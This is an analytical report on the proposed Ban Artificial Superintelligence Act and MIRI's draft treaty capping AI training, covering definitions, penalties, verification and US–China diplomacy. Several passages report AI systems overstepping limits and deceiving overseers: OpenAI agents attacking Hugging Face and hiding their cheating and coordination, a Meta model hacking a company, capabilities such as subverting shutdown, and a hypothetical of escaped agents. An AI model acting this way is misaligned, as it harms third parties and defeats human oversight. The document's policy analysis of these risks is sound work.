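The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make it a crime to build the most capable kind of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let a company keep training more capable models until one posed an imminent danger.

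The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had organised an earlier call for a ban in October 2025. Its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. They wanted a prohibition until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Sanders and Casar's ban would be permanent, although a later Congress could repeal it.

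### The ban, the pause and the charters

The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing artificial superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It would also pause the development of "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as any system trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would begin at once and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

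After the pause, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. A charter is a licence for the whole company, like the one a national bank holds. The company would also have to submit a plan before developing a model and get the department's approval before releasing it. Regulators would have full access to its systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The bill would thus regulate each company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, and also license each model, as ControlAI proposes.

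The length of the pause would depend heavily on the president. The Department of Homeland Security took over most of its agencies about three months after its founding statute became law in 2002, but those agencies already existed. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to recruit most of its experts, and the Senate would have to confirm its secretary. A president could lengthen the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by declaring a small department fully staffed and issuing weak rules. Until the department opened, federal prosecutors would presumably have to enforce the pause without its help.

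### "Match or exceed" and "exceeds"

The definition of superintelligence appears to have narrowed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Their press release of 23 September, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Both versions also cover a system able to disempower humanity, whatever its other abilities.

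| Hypothetical system | Wording of 3 September | Wording of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Plays chess better than any person but does nothing else | Not covered | Not covered |
| Does most office work as well as a competent professional, but no better | Covered | Not covered |
| Beats experts at mathematics, programming and hacking but is worse than people at most other tasks | Arguably covered | Probably not covered |
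| Outperforms people at most cognitive tasks | Covered | Covered |
| Is unremarkable at most tasks but could plan and carry out the overthrow of the government | Covered | Covered |

The office worker in the second row is roughly what developers call artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI has openly pursued since its founding. The earlier wording would have made that goal illegal. The later wording would let a company reach it after the pause, with the department's approval, but go no further.

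Ganglani (2026) argues in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that no current model meets the definition, because the best ones still fail at tasks a competent intern can do. This argument is stronger under the later wording than under the earlier one, because a model can fail at some of an intern's tasks and still match people across a broad range of others. Frontier models already write much of their developers' code.

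Neither version specifies which humans to use for the comparison. A model might give better medical advice than an average adult but worse than a cardiologist. A regulator could also count law as one domain or divide it into tax, contracts and twenty others, so a model could exceed people in most domains on one list and fewer than half on another.

The September summary also covered a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the prohibited level, but the later press release omits this phrase. Without it, a developer could stop just below the limit and leave the last round of fine-tuning to a customer. But including it would require courts to decide what counts as "easily", for example whether a modification that takes a month and costs $10 million qualifies.

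The test for disempowering humanity changed too. The earlier version included systems capable of "undermining" the US government, which could have extended to a very good propaganda tool. The later press release mentions only overthrowing it. Ganglani thinks this part of the definition could cover a narrow model that can design a pathogen. That seems doubtful if the model must be able to carry out the destruction as well as plan it, because someone would still have to make and release the pathogen.

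Vagueness is also a legal problem, because a criminal law has to give people fair notice of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because judges had no reliable way to decide which earlier crimes counted as violent. The new department could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a list of tests and passing scores. Congress already lets the Attorney General add new drugs to the list of banned substances, and the Court upheld that power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). But a published test would show developers how to stay just under the limit.

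### Dangerous capabilities in existing models

The bill also addresses what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to deceive humans, modify the system's own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The September summary names two further dangerous capabilities, subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks.

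Some models have already shown capabilities on these lists. OpenAI agents carried out an unauthorised cyberattack on Hugging Face and tried to hide their cheating and coordination, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that a Meta model hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access.

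Casar told reporters that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT". Whether that is true depends on how the law would treat a model with a listed capability. Roll Call describes a ban on such systems. Under the September summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and Stan reports that the later summary treats self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. A ban could make the strongest models illegal immediately, while the other approaches would let a developer keep a model and try to fix it.

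Removing a capability is difficult. A model trained to refuse requests for attack code usually keeps the underlying knowledge, which a jailbreak can bring out. If the department insisted on complete removal, developers might have to make their models worse at programming, because finding a software flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Accepting refusals and filters instead would mean relying on safeguards like those that the Amazon researchers got around in Fable 5.

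### AI systems that build AI

Casar said the bill would ban "AI building AI", also known as recursive self-improvement. If a model helps to design a better successor, which then designs a still better one, AI capabilities could advance faster than developers can test them, and a company could pass the legal limit before anyone noticed.

Ganglani objects that self-improvement is a matter of degree. Engineers have long used programs to choose training settings, and coding agents now write and run tests of other AI systems. Later, an agent might propose a new training method, run the experiments and leave an engineer to choose among the results. Finally, it might train its successor without human approval. As with ControlAI's version of this ban, Congress would have to decide where on this scale the offence begins.

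The sponsors' press release refers to AI developing new AI "instead of humans", which suggests that they mainly want to stop AI development that doesn't involve people. Congress could write this as a rule about conduct, such as requiring a named engineer to approve every change to a training run. Inspectors could check the approvals, but would struggle to prove that a model could improve itself. However, an engineer who receives a thousand proposed changes a day may approve them without reading them.

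### Banning a capability before anyone has seen it

A developer can estimate from smaller runs how well a large model will predict text, but forecasting which new tasks the model will be able to do is much harder. A company might therefore start an apparently lawful training run and discover at the end that it had built something illegal. By then the weights would exist, and someone could steal them.

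The compute threshold avoids this problem because it does not depend on what a model can do. A developer using the 20,000 chips in the earlier example would reach 10^25 operations after about 12 days. Under the pause, the developer would have to stop training at that point or not begin.

This makes the pause easier to enforce than the ban, but less precise. It would stop many models that were far from superintelligent and, like any compute threshold, would fail to cover others, such as small models distilled from larger ones.

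Once the pause ended, the department would rely on plans submitted before training and on monitoring throughout a model's life cycle. If it adopted Smith's idea of regular tests during training, the developer of the 9 × 10^25 FLOP model might have to stop training to test it after every 10^25 operations. A sudden improvement between two tests would be a reason to halt the run before the model crossed the limit.

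The law would also need to cover developers that cross the limit by accident. If reporting the model could send a company's executives to prison and get its technology destroyed, they would have a strong reason to keep quiet. Leniency for a company that stopped at once and notified the department would reduce that incentive. It would have to be limited to companies that had followed an approved plan, because otherwise any developer could claim that it crossed the limit by accident.

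### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Tom's Guide reports that certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who "recklessly" violate the law could face up to 20 years in prison. In criminal law, recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that a forbidden system existed or that someone broke the pause, and that the defendant was responsible and went ahead despite knowing the risk.

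Sanders compares the penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. One federal law punishes taking part in a foreign terrorist power's nuclear programme with up to 20 years in prison, but only if the person acts wilfully. His bill requires a less guilty state of mind, even though superintelligence is much harder to identify than a nuclear weapon.

A breach of the pause would be fairly easy to prove. The chip supplier, the cloud company and the electricity company would all have records, and executives who approved a budget for 20,000 chips could hardly claim not to know what the chips were for. Building superintelligence would be far harder to prove. The two sides' experts would disagree about what "most domains" meant, and the defence could show the jury simple questions that the model got wrong.

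The recklessness requirement could also discourage testing, because an executive who has never seen an alarming result is harder to convict. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar objection to using dangerous capabilities as a legal trigger. But refusing to test a very large model might itself be reckless, especially if the company's approved plan called for the tests. The department's access to staff and systems would also make it harder for executives to remain deliberately ignorant.

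Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. Scripps News reports that a company could also have to surrender its technology to the government for destruction, which would raise the takings questions discussed earlier. Revoking a charter would be a narrower punishment than dissolution, since a company like Google could lose its advanced AI business but keep its search engine.

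Courts may hesitate to dissolve a company over a disputed definition, partly because they could not undo a mistaken dissolution. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then Andersen had lost its clients and almost all its staff.

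### What whistleblowers could add

The engineers who train a model and the researchers who test it are the most likely to know that it has crossed the limit. Outsiders may see only how much electricity the company uses. Even the company's leaders may find out late, as OpenAI's did after the Hugging Face attack.

A project stays secret only if everyone who understands it keeps quiet. Suppose 50 people know that a company is breaking the law and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. At 5% each, it rises to about 92%. Employees influence one another, however, so the chance could be much lower in a company whose staff are loyal to its leaders or hold shares that would become worthless if it closed.

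Congress could raise the odds of catching violators by paying informants. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. A similar share would be worth little if the company's main asset were a model that the government had to destroy, so the reward would probably have to come from a separate fund. Limiting criminal liability to decision-makers would also help, since an engineer who feared prosecution for her own work would be less willing to testify.

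### The case for the ban

The sponsors argue that voluntary restraint has failed. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, and claims that none had taken meaningful steps to back this up. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that his company had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again. Even if that is true, a company can reverse a voluntary slowdown, particularly if its competitors never stopped.

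Altman also told the council that even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe would be unacceptable. If the catastrophe were human extinction, a 0.1% chance would mean about 8 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. A person can therefore support the ban without believing that disaster is likely.

Some employees of the leading AI developers have endorsed the bill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, considers an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Their endorsements deserve some weight because both men know the work and have a financial interest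 in its continuing. But they volunteered their support, so their views do not show what most of their colleagues think.

### Objections and replies

The think tank ITIF (2026), which also opposes data centre moratoria, called the ban a profound mistake. Its president, Daniel Castro, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI and that he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. One example in his favour is DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised tool that predicts the shapes of proteins and used far less than 10^25 operations in training. Still, the pause would delay any benefits that depend on larger general models, and the permanent ban would give up whatever only a superintelligence could achieve.

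A second objection is that the government might regulate AI incompetently or politically. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a conservative commentary, accepts that the dangers are serious but doubts that Washington can manage them, citing the Postal Service's $9 billion loss in 2025. It admits that this loss proves little about an AI regulator. Its concern about politicised decisions is stronger. The president can fire a cabinet secretary at will, unlike the members of the balanced commission that ControlAI wants, and a judge had already found that the Pentagon illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. An administration that could revoke charters would have a much more effective way to punish a company it disliked.

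Some AI safety campaigners also had reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but said "a more measured approach" was necessary, according to Roll Call.

The ban would not bind developers outside American jurisdiction, including those in China. The bill would direct the government to pursue international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad. Sanders cites the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, according to Pinsent Masons. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked in September for a more modest agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

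### Prospects in the new Congress

The bill was still in committee in the autumn and will lapse in early January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will have to introduce it again. The Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Democratic victories in November improve its chances, but like the FRONTIER Act it would still need some Republican votes in the Senate, and many more in both houses to override a veto. President Trump told the United Nations that he would not "stifle" AI.

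Many Democrats may also prefer a narrower bill. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Ganglani expects the ban to fail but thinks it could make milder rules look like a reasonable compromise. Approval before release is the part most likely to survive in another bill, since Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act already includes it.

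## An international cap on training: the draft agreement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Sanders and Casar's bill would ban superintelligence in the United States but rely on diplomacy to prevent it elsewhere. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has studied the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, have drafted a treaty for that purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting large training runs worldwide, possibly for decades. Governments would lift the halt once AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. One sign of this might be that researchers had been solving problems in alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, for several years.

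### Who joins first

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could add other members later. The Council would act by consensus, and either government could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which would run the agreement from day to day. The head of the Technical Body could change a limit at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

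Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China because most frontier development happens there. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but others continued, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The two governments would therefore have to bring in nearly all other countries, by offering them security and access to AI infrastructure or by threatening sanctions.

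Taiwan is a special difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China does not recognise it as a state. There is a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States.

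### The training limits

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer needs approval and may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

The cap of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold and a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's. Those laws only impose duties on developers that exceed their thresholds. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example would reach the cap in about 28 hours.

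Between 50 and 100 models were already above the cap in mid-2025. Many of them have published weights, so governments could not stop people from using them. The draft instead limits how much more anyone may train them. The developer in the earlier example used 200 times the permitted amount for reinforcement learning alone.

The draft would require a licence for training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A university that wanted to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, would have to show the Technical Body all its code and data in advance. An American and a Chinese inspector would then have to approve the run in writing at the data centre, and either could refuse. During training, the Technical Body could ask for copies of the model and pause the run if it saw worrying abilities.

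A domestic agency would issue ControlAI's training licence, which would start at 10^25 FLOP, a thousand times higher. Under MIRI's draft, a Chinese official could stop an American university's project after seeing how it worked. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices, but they could remember what they had read. Scher and colleagues accept that verification might leak sensitive information.

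The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove that a particular model met the definition. Under Sanders's bill, a prosecutor could not rely on such a presumption once the pause ended. The Technical Body could authorise training runs above the limits for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

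Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed much higher caps in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running one. His training cap was above any model publicly known at the time, so it would have stopped further growth without banning what developers were already doing. MIRI's training cap is a thousand times lower. It leaves more room for error, since nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, but developers would have to give up far more.

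### Chips, research and countries that stay out

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared facility. It would then give the Technical Body a register of the chips' types, locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Moving any AI chips would require 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

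Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At the speeds in the European Commission's sample calculation, sixteen H100s would take about two weeks to perform 10^22 operations and four years to perform 10^24. A single unregistered group of chips would therefore be too slow to break the training ban. Registered chips could keep running existing models. The US government might have to use eminent domain to bring privately owned chips together.

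Researchers could still find ways to achieve more with each operation under a limit on compute, so the draft also prohibits research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would monitor them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. In the United States, a ban on publishing the research would face the First Amendment objections that Mark and Scher described, and a treaty cannot override the Constitution.

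The Executive Council would also approve challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice. Scher and colleagues take the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose executive council can block such an inspection only by a three-quarters majority. The Council in MIRI's draft would decide by consensus. If that rule applied to inspections, the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Each could still monitor the other with its own satellites and spies, as Scher and colleagues expect both to do.

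Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. If one of them still tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project in other ways. This language is broad enough to cover sabotage or an air strike on a data centre. But a treaty does not bind a country that never joined it, and the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Scher and colleagues think such measures are justified because a single superintelligence could kill everyone, wherever it was built. The NPT, by contrast, has survived even though four countries outside it acquired nuclear weapons.

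### Proposals modelled on nuclear bodies

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar International AI Agency, which would both help countries share the benefits of AI and monitor how well they regulated their frontier developers.

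A Secure Chips Agreement, based on the NPT, would give countries a reason to cooperate, because only those whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that the chip industry is better suited to this than the nuclear industry. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers worldwide, while each item that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

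Belfield's agency would let certified countries keep training larger models. MIRI's cap would stop everyone from doing so, including the United States and China, because Scher and colleagues think no regulator yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe. The NPT treats countries unequally. It lets five keep nuclear weapons for now and asks the rest to forgo them in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise of disarmament talks.

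Belfield's plan would be easier to start, since the United States already controls chip exports and other governments want the chips. But a developer could follow its country's certified rules and still cause a catastrophe if the rules were inadequate. Belfield also imagines the United States and its allies pooling their frontier training in one project and seeking agreements with adversaries last, whereas MIRI would begin with China.

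### How a fixed cap decays

As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years:

compute needed = compute needed today ÷ g^t

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that g is about 3. For a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, the table shows how the compute required would change at that rate and at a hypothetical rate of 6, which might follow if AI systems took over more of the research.

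| Years from now | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

The capability comes within MIRI's cap after a little over four years at the threefold rate, or about two and a half years at the sixfold rate. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of about 7 on its own.

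The Technical Body could lower the training cap to keep up, but it would also have to lower the limit on unregistered chips. At the threefold rate, that limit would fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. The agreement's long-term success therefore depends on the research ban, although the ban is harder to enforce than the limits on chips.

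Developers can also divide a training run among distant sites. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model the same size as the university's in the example above, using up to 14 servers on three continents, each with eight H100s. MIRI's draft counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so such a run would be illegal if the developer did not declare it, but enforcing the rule would depend on someone detecting the run. A hundred hidden groups of 16 chips could in principle perform 10^24 operations in about two weeks, though slow connections between them would add to the time.

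Developers could also get around the cap by distilling models trained before the agreement, which would stay in use, into small new models. The draft's list of approved techniques covers the generation of training data, so the Technical Body could forbid distillation in runs above 10^22 FLOP, but nobody would check smaller runs.

A training cap also lets developers use more compute to run a model. They could let a model like o1 reason for longer, or have hundreds of agents work together. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP per second addresses this directly, but it equals the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s, which could run a great many agents.

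MIRI's draft has no such limit because Scher and colleagues thought the models of 2025 were safe enough to keep using. They warned that if a model could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. The draft is therefore less adequate at the end of 2026, when frontier models do a growing share of their developers' work.

### What inspectors could detect

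Inspectors would find the largest data centres most easily. Intelligence agencies probably know where these are already, because satellites can photograph the buildings and their cooling systems. New chips are also fairly easy to track, since few companies make them. The chips already in circulation are harder to find, as the wide range of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate suggests. Asking owners to declare them would not be enough, because each government would suspect the other of hiding some.

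Inspectors at a declared facility would have to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one. Scher and colleagues think this would require continuous physical access at first. Today's chips have limited security, and an owner could avoid new monitoring features by refusing to update the chips' software.

Belfield describes a less intrusive idea from 2023, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not reply in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the calculation, which protects trade secrets but makes it harder to show that a busy chip is being used to break the rules. Reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty because a model trained this way spends much of its training producing answers, as it does when it serves customers.

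Inspectors might arrive too late to prevent an open breach of MIRI's cap, but they could warn of one. A site with 100,000 H100s could pass the cap in under six hours, while the draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any registered cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. The site would need about 23 days to train a frontier model with 10^26 operations, so inspectors would still have time to raise the alarm before it finished. Other governments could then try to disable the site, which is one reason the draft calls for chips to be gathered in known places.

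### The race argument

Opponents of a pause often argue that if one country stops, its rival will take the lead. President Trump said in November, "Whoever wins SI wins" (quoted in Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI.

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to restrain their developers or race. Winning the race is worth 10 and losing is worth 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If both hold back, each gets 6 from using existing AI safely. But if either country races, there is some risk of a catastrophe that lowers each country's result by 100. The table gives the average result for the United States at two levels of risk, and the results for China are symmetrical.

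| What the two countries do | 1% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| Only the United States races | 8.9 | −1 |
| Both race | about 4 | −5.5 |
| Only China races | −1 | −10 |

At a 1% risk, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, like the humans and AI systems in Salib and Goldstein's argument. The United States gets 8.9 instead of 6 by racing if China holds back, and 4 instead of −1 if China races. A country that held back alone would give the other the lead, so both race and each gets 4.

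At a 10% risk, the lead is no longer worth the danger if China holds back, because the United States gets 6 by doing the same and −1 by racing. If China races, the United States still does better by racing, because it faces the danger anyway and might win. Each country's best choice now depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than about a 39% chance that China will.

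Verification can provide that confidence. At the lower risk, it also has to deter cheating, because each country would still be tempted. If inspectors discover a secret project early enough for the other country to join the race on equal terms, the cheating country gets 4 instead of 8.9. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of early discovery exceeds about 59%.

These payoffs are invented, but they show why people who disagree about the risk also disagree about the race. Scher and colleagues treat even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable. Trump told other leaders in November that AI was "almost completely good" (Hindustan Times, *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*). Someone who believes that will see little reason to give up a lead.

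A country can also pause alone without losing its lead if the pause is short enough. If American models were still seven months ahead of Chinese ones on average, a three-month American pause would leave a lead of about four months. Chinese developers might also slow down, to the extent that they learn from the answers of American models. A pause of several years would need China's participation.

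### Calls for a common slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would do the same, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

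A pact among competitors to slow down would limit training, which admitting evaluators does not do. Such a pact might take the form of a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act.

Amodei and Altman took their concerns to the UN Security Council on 23 September. The Council can impose binding measures on all countries, but the United States and China each have a veto, so it could not impose a cap that either opposed. That week, after a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed that his country led China by at least a year and did not want to share its technology.

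### The talks between the United States and China

The two governments had begun to discuss AI despite this. Their officials held a first dialogue during trade talks in the United States shortly before the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

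An incident channel between America and China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, for example, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said the channel's value would depend on what counted as an incident and who was at each end. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

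Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the United States had issued its rule on renting advanced chips abroad, and China had threatened countermeasures. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi and President Biden made a similar but narrower agreement in 2024, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

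Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither side announced a major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes.

On the day of the meeting, Trump told APEC leaders that the United States would not let anyone control or stifle the technology. The next day, he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

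Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. An incident channel or an exchange of testing methods would fit that aim, but MIRI's cap would give up the American lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

The guardrails could still cover rules that apply before a model's release. In a 24 November essay in the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. No separate round of the dialogue appears to have become public by that date. Trump was due to host Xi at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.
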